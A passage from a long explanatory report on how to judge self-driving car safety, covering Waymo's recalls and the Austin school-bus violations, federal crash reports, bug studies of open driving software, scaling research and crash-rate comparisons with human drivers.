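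The definition also omits long stops that end when a remote assistant's advice gets the car moving again, because no human has driven it. The briefing cites the San Francisco power cut as an example of immobilized cars, but adds that the cars eventually completed their trips. Any that did so without a human driving them would not meet the definition. The reports will therefore not show how often cars need advice, the figure that seven companies refused to give Senator Markey's office.

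The regular reports could also miss most of a recent problem with Waymo's taxis. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how the DMV restricted the company's freeway driving in California on November 11, 2026, because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. In 2017, Waymo had listed construction zones among the complex driving tasks it had taught its cars to handle. It may well have taught them to handle the zones it had tested, but freeway work zones may be a different problem. A deployed car that drives into a work zone and out again has not crashed or become stuck, and its hard braking is exempt from reporting. The company therefore doesn't have to include the incident in any of the new regular reports unless a police officer sees it and issues a notice.

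## Recalls and crash reports: whether repairs hold

American law requires a company to recall its cars when it decides they have a safety defect, even if the defect is in software that it can replace without any car leaving the depot. The company sends NHTSA, the road safety regulator, a report named after Part 573 of the federal vehicle regulations. Unlike a disengagement report, it covers one failure in detail and must include what the company did about it.

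On the form, the company gives the number of cars involved, the defect and its danger, the events that led to the recall, and the remedy, including how the new version differs from the old. The form also has a field for the cause, which Waymo left blank in its filings on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, although it explained some of the causes under other headings. NHTSA follows up on some omissions. Waymo did not yet have a final repair when it recalled its cars for driving into floodwater, and NHTSA told the company to describe the remedy in an amended report.

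A good filing can therefore show whether anyone has located the cause, which is the first of the five questions. The form has no field for the variants that engineers tested, for harm the repair caused elsewhere, or for how often the failure occurred per thousand opportunities. Companies also tend to file soon after the repair or before it, when nobody can know whether the failure will return.

Checking whether a failure recurs after a repair is a stronger test than reading one description of it, because engineers may describe a cause just as confidently when they have misunderstood it. Once the repaired cars are back on the road, a bystander with a camera can record a recurrence without knowing anything about the software.

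### Six recalls at Waymo

Six of Waymo's recalls between 2024 and 2026 show how much the stated causes and remedies vary.

| Recall | Cars | Stated cause or defect | Remedy | Known recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, February 2024 | 444 | Wrong prediction of how a vehicle towed at an angle would move | New software | None known |
| Utility pole, June 2024 | 672 | Pole given a low damage score; no hard road edge on the map | New software and map changes | None known |
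| Gates and chains, May 2025 | About 1,200 | Software could let the car hit gates, chains and similar barriers | New software | None known |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Car wrongly concluded that it was blocking the bus | New software | At least seven violations in Austin |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Car slowed for deep water on faster roads but might not stop | Driving restrictions, with a final remedy to follow | None known |
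| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | New software and operational changes | California restricted freeway driving in November |

The number of cars recalled has grown because the fleet has grown. It doesn't show how severe a defect is, because a defect in shared software usually means recalling most of the cars.

The first recall came after two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes, and the software misjudged where the pickup would go. Waymo located the cause precisely, but vehicles towed at such an angle are so rare that years without another crash would be only weak evidence that the repair works.

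In the second case, a car driving through a Phoenix alley hit a wooden pole at about 8 mph. Its software had given the pole a low damage score, underestimating how much harm a collision would do. Waymo corrected the scoring and added road edges to its maps. The new scores should help with similar poles anywhere, while a map edit, like the one for the steaming manhole, helps only in the places it covers.

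VCPost's *Waymo Recalls Over 3,000 Self-Driving Vehicles Due to Software Glitch* (2025) reports that a year later the company recalled more than 1,200 cars over collisions with roadway barriers. Poles, gates and chains are all stationary, and a human driver would plainly avoid them. The software may have failed to avoid them for different reasons, but the public descriptions are too brief for an outsider to tell whether these were separate defects or variants of one.

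The flooding recall began on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better detection alone would not have helped, because the car had already noticed the hazard. Stopping for all standing water would be easy to program, but it would strand cars at puddles. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Like keeping cars off snowy roads, this reduces the danger without making the cars better at judging floods, and in May Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

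Waymo's first attempt at a repair for construction zones failed. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work. The company restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones and into lanes with active construction.

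According to the filing, the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognise the work zone, or both. A car that sees the cones but swerves through them to avoid something else needs different priorities, while a car that doesn't recognise the zone needs better perception. The June software, which every driverless car had by June 29, addressed both problems and made the cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. In November, California banned the company's freeway driving because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, which suggests that this second attempt wasn't enough either.

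### The Austin school buses

The school-bus recall offers the best public test of a repair because someone other than Waymo was counting the violations. Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In 2024 the Austin Independent School District put cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

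Austin ISD cameras recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses 19 times between August 19, 2025, the first day of school, and November 14, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes a November video in which a car stops while a student crosses in front of it, then accelerates before the student is out of the road. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a similar incident in Atlanta.

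Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the trouble to an apparently unrelated change in how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The change came in a software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The repair made staying still for an active school bus take priority over getting out of its way.

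This answers the first question unusually clearly. It also illustrates the fourth, since a change to one part of the software had harmed another. But the explanation may not cover all of the district's cases. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, the earliest from September 25, while the district had counted 19 violations by mid-November. Some of the other seven may have happened before the faulty release was widely used, in which case they had a different cause. Waymo did not account for them in the filing.

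| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 5, 2025 | Waymo starts installing the repair and tells the district that updates are in place |
| November 5–14 | Five more violations |
| November 17 | Waymo finishes updating its cars |
| November 20 | The district demands that the cars stay off the road during bus hours |
| December 1 | A car passes a bus that is loading students |
| Early December | Waymo tests two cars with seven of the district's buses |
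| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |
| December 11, 13 and 19 | Three more violations |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Two more violations |
| March 25 | Another violation |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens a new investigation into whether the repair was adequate |

The five November violations are weaker evidence against Waymo's repair than Austin ISD thought, because they all happened before Waymo had finished installing it. The cars involved may still have had the old software. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the district's lawyers, cited these violations, which came after November 5, as evidence that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The violations do show that Waymo's assurance was premature.

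The later violations are harder to excuse. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that on December 1 the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed it. The next four dates come from Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. One of those dates, December 13, may be slightly off because it was a Saturday, but the list matches the district's total of 24 violations by mid-January.

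Waymo refused to suspend service during bus hours. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that at a November meeting Waymo staff initially rejected the district's view that the cars endangered students. The company later stressed that no collision had occurred and wrote in the recall filing that the sensors remained fully functional as the cars passed the buses. That is only partly reassuring, because working sensors cannot detect a child hidden behind a bus.

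Pickford also said that human drivers rarely reoffend after a ticket, while "the Waymos were not learning". About 98% of the drivers ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. But one person may encounter only a few stopped buses in a semester, while a fleet may encounter many every day and so have far more chances to reoffend. Waymo's violations were also a tiny share of the district's total, which is a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Neither comparison shows whether a Waymo car or a human is more likely to illegally pass a particular bus, because nobody has published how often each encounters one.

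The January 12 incident had a cause that the recall did not cover. In the NTSB's reconstruction, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

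The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and it added the March 25 violation to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026 and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the problem and covers 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not concluded that the repair failed. It withheld the total number of incidents from its public summary as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).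 Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a faulty car passes one in every 500 stopped school buses. Even unrepaired, it would sometimes go a long time without a mistake. The chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − 1/500)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 1,500. So after about 1,500 clean encounters, an outsider could be 95% confident that the rate was now below one in 500. Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculation relied on the same rule, known as the rule of three, but counted miles instead of buses.

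A car can pass that test even if the fault remains. If the repair only halved the failure rate, to one in 1,000, the car would have about a 22% chance of completing 1,500 encounters without a failure. If the repair reduced the rate to one in 10,000, the chance would be 86%, so even a very good repair would fail about one time in seven. After one failure, the test needs about 2,400 encounters in total to support the same conclusion.

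The one-in-500 rate is invented, and the public record doesn't contain the figures needed to replace it with a real one. In January 2026 Waymo said that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country (Insurance Journal, 2026; Education Week, 2026). It didn't say how many of these buses were in Austin, or how many were stopped with their signals on. An encounter might include following a moving bus for a block. Given the district's average of 1.5 violations a week that autumn, the failure rate was one in 50 if Austin's Waymo cars met 75 signalling buses a week, or one in 500 if they met 750.

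Counting violations per school week avoids the need for the missing number of encounters, provided the cars keep meeting buses about equally often. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without a violation would be enough for 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. There were about six weeks of school between November 17 and January 14, allowing for holidays. The old rate would have produced about nine violations in that time, and there were six. Even with no change in the rate, six or fewer would occur about one time in five, so this is poor evidence that the November repair helped.

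After that, the record improves sharply. The Texas Tribune reported a total of 25 tickets by early March, the same as the number of violations known by January 14, and the next reported violation came on March 25. That leaves about nine school weeks without a known violation, and the old rate would have produced 13 or 14 in that time. Luck cannot plausibly explain this. If Waymo is right that it has received no citations since March, Austin's record since then is better still.

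### A poor repair, a wider problem or more driving

At least one of the violations after November 17 does not show that the original repair failed. On January 12, the car drove on because a person had given it the wrong answer. The simplest explanation for the violations is that the repair was poor and cars continued to drive on because their software registered them as being in the way. That could be true of some of the December violations, whose cause nobody has published. Koopman wrote that the recall had failed to address the issue fully.

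That incident and other evidence suggest that the illegal passes had several causes and that the recall covered only one. Waymo's filing describes cars that were stopping or had stopped, then set off again too soon. In that incident, however, the car needed help to decide whether a bus's signals were on, which a licensed driver is expected to recognise without asking. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, also told School Transportation News that some of the cars did not stop before passing. In December, after installing the repair, Waymo collected data on the district's buses, apparently to improve how its cars recognised their signals.

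More driving could explain a rising count even if the software was getting better. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first investigation, and they now cover more than four million. The faulty release was also in wide use for only about nine weeks before the repair, while NHTSA may have counted later incidents over much of the following year.

Suppose the cars drove 18 million miles with the faulty release and 90 million school-year miles after the repair. The incident rate per mile would have fallen by about 80% if 51% of the incidents came after the repair, but nearly quadrupled if 95% did. Both percentages are majorities, so NHTSA's wording alone cannot show whether the cars improved. The public list from Austin, with 19 violations before the repair and seven after, doesn't settle the question because NHTSA evidently counted a different set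 of incidents.

The second explanation fits the evidence best, though more driving probably added to NHTSA's later numbers. Extra miles cannot explain why a repaired car passes a bus whose lights have been flashing for a minute. The long clean period in Austin after January suggests that the remaining causes there were mostly fixable as well, though nobody outside the company knows whether the improvement came from new software, better instructions for remote assistants or something else. Because Austin's buses carry cameras, Waymo may also have learned more about them than about buses elsewhere. In a city without such cameras, the same mistake is much less likely to lead to a citation.

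### When Tesla's cameras cannot see

Another federal investigation concerns a failure that Tesla may not be able to fix with software. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving in about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes, in Arizona, killed a pedestrian.

A camera facing a low sun may record only a white patch where a person is standing. No software can recover what the camera did not capture, so this is a limit in principle for that camera at that moment. But glare does not blind radar, and fog and dust affect it much less. Critics therefore argue that the limit comes from Tesla's decision to leave out other sensors. One critic, John Krafcik, used to run Waymo, which sells the rival approach. He called the cameras-only approach "myopic", as Electrek's *Waymo founder trashes Tesla safety as Waymos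 illegally pass school buses* reported.

Tesla's case is stronger than that criticism implies. People drive by sight and cope with fog by slowing down. Extra sensors cost money, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that they can make a car less safe when their readings conflict with the cameras'. The system is also Level 2, so a human driver can take over when the view gets worse.

How well that works depends on how early the warning comes. Suppose fog hides an obstacle until it is 40 metres away. A car that brakes automatically after a 0.3-second delay, slowing at 7 metres per second squared, can stop in time from about 78 km/h. With the same braking, a driver who takes two seconds to respond can stop only from about 49 km/h. Warning the driver when the obstacle appears is therefore too late at ordinary main-road speeds. The car has to detect that its view is deteriorating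 and slow down, or alert the driver, well before an obstacle appears.

NHTSA has focused on this question instead of ruling on which sensors a car should have. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall request, and expanded it to about 3.2 million cars. It said that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or warn the driver until immediately before impact.

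Under American law, a safety defect is an unreasonable risk, whether or not engineers know how to make the cameras see better. Tesla could reduce the risk by having the system slow down or switch off earlier, without solving the problem of driving in thick fog. Driving on when the cameras can't see enough is therefore a defect, even if engineers have no way to make them see more. How reliably the system can detect that its view is too poor has to be measured, and crash investigations alone give little idea how often it gets this right.

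### Crash reports with the cause blacked out

Investigations like these draw partly on crash reports that companies have had to file since 2021 under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which covers automated driving and Level 2 assistance. Companies must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the harm was above a set threshold. Each report gives the date, location, road type, weather, light, speed, injuries, what the car hit, and a short narrative of the crash. NHTSA publishes the reports as a spreadsheet.

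Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information:

- the version of the automated system
- whether the car was inside its operational design domain
- the narrative

The version, domain and narrative fields in a crash report are the most useful for telling a fixable defect from an open problem. The version would show whether a car had received a repair before it crashed, and the domain field would show whether the company had designed the car to drive there. The narrative is the only place for an explanation. Waymo has generally published its narratives, but Tesla withheld its own for years, so readers learned little more than how fast the car was going and what kind of object it hit.

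Even a heavily redacted report can help test a repair. A reader can check whether Waymo's cars kept hitting poles after the June 2024 recall by filtering the reports by company and type of object, then comparing the crash dates with the recall date. A published narrative would help distinguish a crash in which the software underestimated an alley pole from one in which another vehicle pushed the car into a pole. But the order does not require companies to report miles or encounters, so a reader who finds two such crashes before a repair and two after it cannot tell whether they became rarer.

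The reports also depend on what companies choose to include. Cruise's first reports on the 2023 San Francisco crash left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully. Because the order covers only crashes, companies don't have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In Austin, the public learned about such cases from cameras on the buses.

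## Bug collections and developers' research papers

Crash reports and recall filings describe software that outsiders cannot read. But a few driving systems have public code, so anyone can compare the faulty code with the change that fixed it. Researchers have sorted hundreds of bugs in these systems by cause.

### Bugs in public code

The best-known collection comes from Apollo, which the Chinese company Baidu started, and Autoware, which began at Nagoya University in Japan. In 2020 Garcia and colleagues searched both projects' commits (records of code changes) and examined 499 bugs by hand. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), they identified 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 affected components. The causes include memory errors and bad data, and the symptoms include driving at the wrong speed or along the wrong path.

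A memory error in a car is much like one in a web browser. For example, a program might delete its record of a parked van and then try to read the van's position. Once programmers find the faulty line, they can correct it for every van on every street, which makes it a fixable defect. Bugs whose root cause is classified as "algorithm" are harder to interpret. A programmer may have miscoded a well-understood method, which is just as easy to correct. Or the code may have followed its method correctly, but the method handled some situation badly, and the repair may be one of many attempts at an open problem.

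Tang and colleagues studied openpilot, driver-assistance software that people install in many makes of car. They collected 235 bugs from 1,293 proposed code changes and 694 reported issues. About 31% of the bugs involved the connection to particular car models, and about 26% involved planning or control. Bugs in the neural network, the hardware and the user interface made up the rest. A taxi company that runs only one or two car models would have far fewer connection bugs, so these percentages depend on the product as well as on how hard driving is.

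*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) classifies the repairs in Apollo and Autoware. Among 2,473 cases that link a repair to a symptom, 364 involved correcting how data moves through the program. Programmers already have good tools for this, including logs, breakpoints and unit tests. On this evidence, a large part of building a self-driving car is ordinary software engineering.

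### Why repaired bugs are a biased sample

Garcia and colleagues found their bugs through the changes that fixed them, so their collection could not include failures that nobody could fix. The resulting bias can be very large.

Suppose a project has 1,000 known failures, of which 900 are ordinary programming errors and 100 involve reading people's intentions. In a year, its engineers repair 800 of the ordinary errors and five of the others. A researcher who studies the repairs will find that 0.6% of them involve reading intentions, although such problems make up 10% of the original failures and 49% of those that remain. As engineers get better at removing ordinary errors, the repairs become a more misleading guide to what is left.

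Unresolved issues would be better evidence, and a collection that draws on issue reports, as Tang's does, could include some. But an issue can also stay open because nobody had time for it, or because it affected one owner of an unusual car. Retrained neural networks are also hard to assess from the public record, which shows only that one large file of numbers replaced another. A reader cannot tell from the numbers which situations the new network handles better.

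Another way around the bias is to look for bad driving first and its cause afterwards. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a program that keeps altering simulated traffic scenes and uses the quality of the car's driving to choose which alterations to pursue. The program exposed 34 bugs, 18 of them in Autoware. Seventeen of the Autoware bugs were previously unknown, so no study of past repairs could have included them. The researchers traced each bug by replaying the simulation and checking, for instance, whether the sensors had read the surroundings correctly.

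Three of the 34 bugs were in the simulator, so a simulated crash is not always the car's fault. The search began with bad driving, but its results included only bugs whose root cause someone had identified. They may therefore leave out cases where a car drives badly because no known method would drive well.

### What more data and computing improve

Developers can test whether a hard problem is becoming more solvable by training larger networks on more driving data and measuring what improves. Waymo's researchers have done this for prediction, which they call motion forecasting.

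Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks on recordings of 5.6 million miles driven by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each network received the road layout, the traffic lights and five seconds of recent movement, and predicted how eight road users at once would move over the next 11 seconds. The smallest network had 900,000 parameters (adjustable internal values) and the largest had 118 million. The researchers set seven computing budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. Within each budget, they compared larger networks trained on fewer examples with smaller networks trained on more, and estimated the best balance between network size and number of examples.

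They then fitted a curve to the best result at each budget:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

C is the amount of computing and L is the loss, which is low when the network gave a high probability to what the road users did. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computing grows. L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never passes. The curve fitted significantly better with the floor than without it.

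Progress on such a curve is steady but requires large increases in computing. If b were −0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times as much computing would reduce the part of the loss above the floor by 37%, and halving that part would take 32 times as much.

Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that much of the floor comes from their own set-up, including the size of the dataset, overlapping examples and the basic description of each scene given to the networks, which leaves out details such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. They do not claim to have measured a limit in principle. Some of the loss must still come from choices that people have not yet made, since no network can predict which way a pedestrian will turn if the pedestrian hasn't decided. Even a true floor would limit forecasting more than safety, because a car that cannot predict what a pedestrian will do can still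 slow down.

In these open-loop tests, the researchers compared the network's forecasts with recordings, so its predictions could not change what happened next. In a closed-loop test, the network drives a simulated car, and an early mistake can lead it into situations that the human driver never faced. Several earlier studies had found that better open-loop scores did not lead to better closed-loop driving.

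Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained their networks to drive and ran them in 30-second simulations, in which other road users either repeated their recorded movements or reacted to the car. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or travelled a significantly different distance from the human driver. Failures became rarer as the computing budget grew, along a curve of similar shape. The researchers think the earlier studies found no such link because those studies compared networks of different designs, whereas the networks here differed mainly in scale.

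This is good evidence that scale improves driving as well as forecasting, but the failure count gives equal weight to a hesitant car and a collision. The researchers also caution that their budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance. They cite Yao and colleagues, who found that their largest networks began to fit the training data too closely and warned against scaling beyond a certain point. Zheng and colleagues, however, reported significant gains from including more long-tail scenes in the training data.

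Rare scenes are hard to collect just by driving more. Collecting 100 examples of a situation that occurs once in 5.6 million miles would take 560 million miles, about twice the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

### How the average can hide the tail

A self-driving car's average prediction error can fall while its predictions in rare situations get worse. Suppose developers test a forecasting network on a million scenes, 300 of them rare. Its predictions are off by an average of 1 metre in ordinary scenes and 10 metres in rare ones, so the overall average is 1.003 metres. After retraining, the error is 0.9 metres in ordinary scenes and 20 metres in rare ones. The overall average has fallen by almost 10%, to 0.906 metres, although the error in rare scenes has doubled. If the developers had instead eliminated every error in the rare scenes, the overall average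 would have fallen by only 0.3%.

The proportion of rare scenes in this example comes from *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 4,021 camera recordings of unusual scenes, each 20 seconds long, for testing end-to-end driving. Waymo's software searched driving logs for scenes that met written criteria, such as cyclists losing control or furniture lying in the road, and people then discarded most of what it found. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, the software selected about 0.1% of the driving, and 0.03% remained after human review.

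The researchers also replaced the usual measure of error, the distance between a planned path and the one the car actually took, because it penalizes a planner that passes an obstacle safely on the other side. Instead, human raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficient driving, with larger deductions possible when faults combined. A planner whose path stays close to one of the three receives that path's score. The score falls as the planned path moves farther away, but never below 4.

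By October 2025, research teams had entered many kinds of planners. Some used vision-language models that reason in words before choosing a path, and others used diffusion, which starts with random noise and refines it into a path.

| Planner | Approach | Rater score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Reasoning in words | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Reasoning in words | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | 7.72 |
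| AutoVLA | Reasoning in words | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small network using three cameras | 7.54 |

Reasoning in words was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score. Poutine came first among these six, but AutoVLA, which uses the same family of language model, barely beat a small network that doesn't reason in words. Some of Poutine's lead may come from its training, because its developers used the rater score itself as the reward, while AutoVLA's developers rewarded low distance error.

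Across 19 entries, distance error and rater score agreed only mildly. A planner called WayNet had one of the lowest distance errors but a much worse rater score than most of its rivals. HMVLM had a mediocre distance error and one of the highest rater scores.

The rater score is also an average. A planner could average 8 by scoring 8 in every scene, or by scoring 10 in two thirds of them and the minimum of 4 in the rest. The second planner would be far more dangerous, because a score of 4 can mean turning right where every rated path turned left. To tell whether severe failures are becoming rarer, readers need the share of scenes with very low scores, preferably for each kind of scene.

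More training on the dataset's own rare scenes raised a simple baseline planner's score on a similar set only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22. Using all the cameras raised it to 7.30, and generating several candidate paths raised it to 7.39. These planners are research models that use only cameras, so the scores do not show how well Waymo's taxis would cope. But the criteria for the dataset already included flooded roads and construction closures months before Waymo recalled its taxis for mishandling both. Knowing of these kinds of situations and having recordings of them was not enough for the company to prevent the failures.

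Generated scenes can supply examples that real driving does not. *CrashDojo* (2026) uses a model based on accidents to create dangerous traffic for testing planners in closed loop. In 300 test scenes, the car under test collided 177 times. An older generator, SAFE-SIM, caused 163 collisions, a difference that could be due to chance. Two versions of another generator caused 106 and 101.

A high number here is a success for the generator, but it does not measure how often the planner would crash on a real road. Other road users also collided with each other in 200 of the 300 scenes, so much of the generated traffic may have been more chaotic than what the car would normally meet. A count of collisions can also include both crashes that a better planner would have avoided and crashes that no planner could have. To separate fixable failures from limits in principle, testers would have to check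 whether any manoeuvre could have avoided each crash.

### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

Crash statistics from the road avoid the problem of artificial traffic. Unlike most of its competitors, Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can compare its crash rate with human drivers'.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. It covers 127 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to September 2025. Its human benchmark combines police crash records for 2023 with detailed traffic counts. The researchers adjusted the benchmark for where and when Waymo's cars drive, because human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends are roughly three to six times the average, and taxis often drive late at night.

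| Outcome of the crash | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) translates the first row into 359 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 80 where human drivers would have had about 440. The paper acknowledges that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison.

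The result depends on several choices, including the adjustment for time and place, which raised the human benchmark by 41% to 71%, depending on the outcome. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be roughly 69% to 75% lower than that of drivers in the same counties, instead of 82% lower. The adjusted figure better estimates what would happen if people drove Waymo's trips, while the unadjusted one is closer to a comparison with ordinary local driving.

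Waymo also raises the human benchmark to account for unreported crashes, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Its running comparison, which adjusts for location but not time of day, also shows an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 271 million miles to June 2026. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate for driverless crashes, because nobody inside them can be hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses the seat-belt field in federal crash reports to measure the effect across driverless operators. Among fairly severe crashes, someone was injured in 44% of those with an occupied driverless car, 14% of those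 with an empty one, and 66% of those with a human-driven car. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human-driven cars.

If all of Waymo's crashes had injured people as often as the crashes of occupied vehicles in Jang's sample, its injury-crash rate would be about 1.6 times as high. The 82% reduction would fall to about 72%, or to 59% without the allowance for unreported crashes. This calculation is crude, partly because Jang's sample includes other companies and ends in 2024. Even so, Waymo keeps an advantage under fairly pessimistic assumptions.

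Waymo drives newer cars than most people do, but this explains very little of its advantage over human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than human drivers in recent models with modern driver assistance.

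### What independent researchers found in the crash reports

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, conducted the independent study that found a 68% lower crash rate over about 50 million miles. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read 977 crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. For Waymo's driverless cars, 64 crashes met that standard or might have. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 60% to 75%, so chance cannot explain the overall result.

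The same data are much weaker for particular kinds of crash. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. They had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high, which is too wide to show whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers at avoiding cyclists. Waymo's later figures, which cover more than five times the distance, show nine cyclist crashes with injuries, compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark.

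Teoh and colleagues also point out that a crash rate below the human average does not make a car "safe". That average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. They restricted their conclusions to the places and years they studied.

Both their work and Jang's depend on narratives that the companies wrote. Jang had a language model read each narrative and decide which vehicle had hit the other, then compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached the same answer in only seven. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame events. In about 18% of crashes with a deployed airbag, the narrative didn't mention the airbag, and the model classed the crash as too minor to report to the police. Jang therefore used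 the recorded contact points, not the narratives, for the main estimate of who hits whom.

### Low crash rates and unsolved problems

As avoidable crashes disappear, the mix of remaining crashes changes. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had been in about 183 crashes with injuries, and 88 of them were front-to-rear collisions with another vehicle. Such collisions make up about a sixth of the total in the human benchmark. Jang estimated that the ratio of striking to being struck in severe rear-end crashes is about an eighth as high for driverless cars as for human drivers.

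A taxi waiting at a red light with cars on both sides can do very little about a driver approaching from behind without braking, so for the taxi that crash is close to unavoidable in principle. If the taxi had braked hard for steam, being hit from behind would be partly its fault. Jang found that driverless cars were stationary less often in rear-end crashes than human-driven cars were (52% compared with 65%), but this doesn't show how many of the driverless cars had braked needlessly beforehand.

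The total can also hide a class of failure. Suppose one unsolved problem causes an injury crash every 50 million miles, or about five of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. If the problem became three times as common, the total would rise to about 194, but chance alone could easily move it by 25 in either direction. Nobody could detect the change from the overall rate, and the fleet would still look about 80% safer than human drivers.

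Crash rates leave out some failures. Illegally passing a school bus or driving into a freeway work zone counts only if it ends in a crash, and the human benchmark in Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that California regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" when they banned the company's freeway driving, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The regulators' finding could be correct even if the cars crash far less often than human drivers on city streets.

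## Engineers' talks and essays compared with journalism

Crash rates measure how well the cars have driven so far, but they are a poor guide to how hard the remaining problems are. To judge that difficulty, outsiders often turn to talks, interviews and essays in which engineers discuss the whole field. Some of the engineers' judgments are now old enough to check against what has happened since.

Engineers' talks and essays need checking because they tend to mix knowledge with guesswork. An engineer who has read a car's log knows what the software did, but their forecast for the industry depends on budgets, rivals, laws and inventions that the log doesn't record.

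### A driving licence in four and a half years

In his early 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson, who was then running Google's self-driving project, said that his older son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years. He added, "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen."

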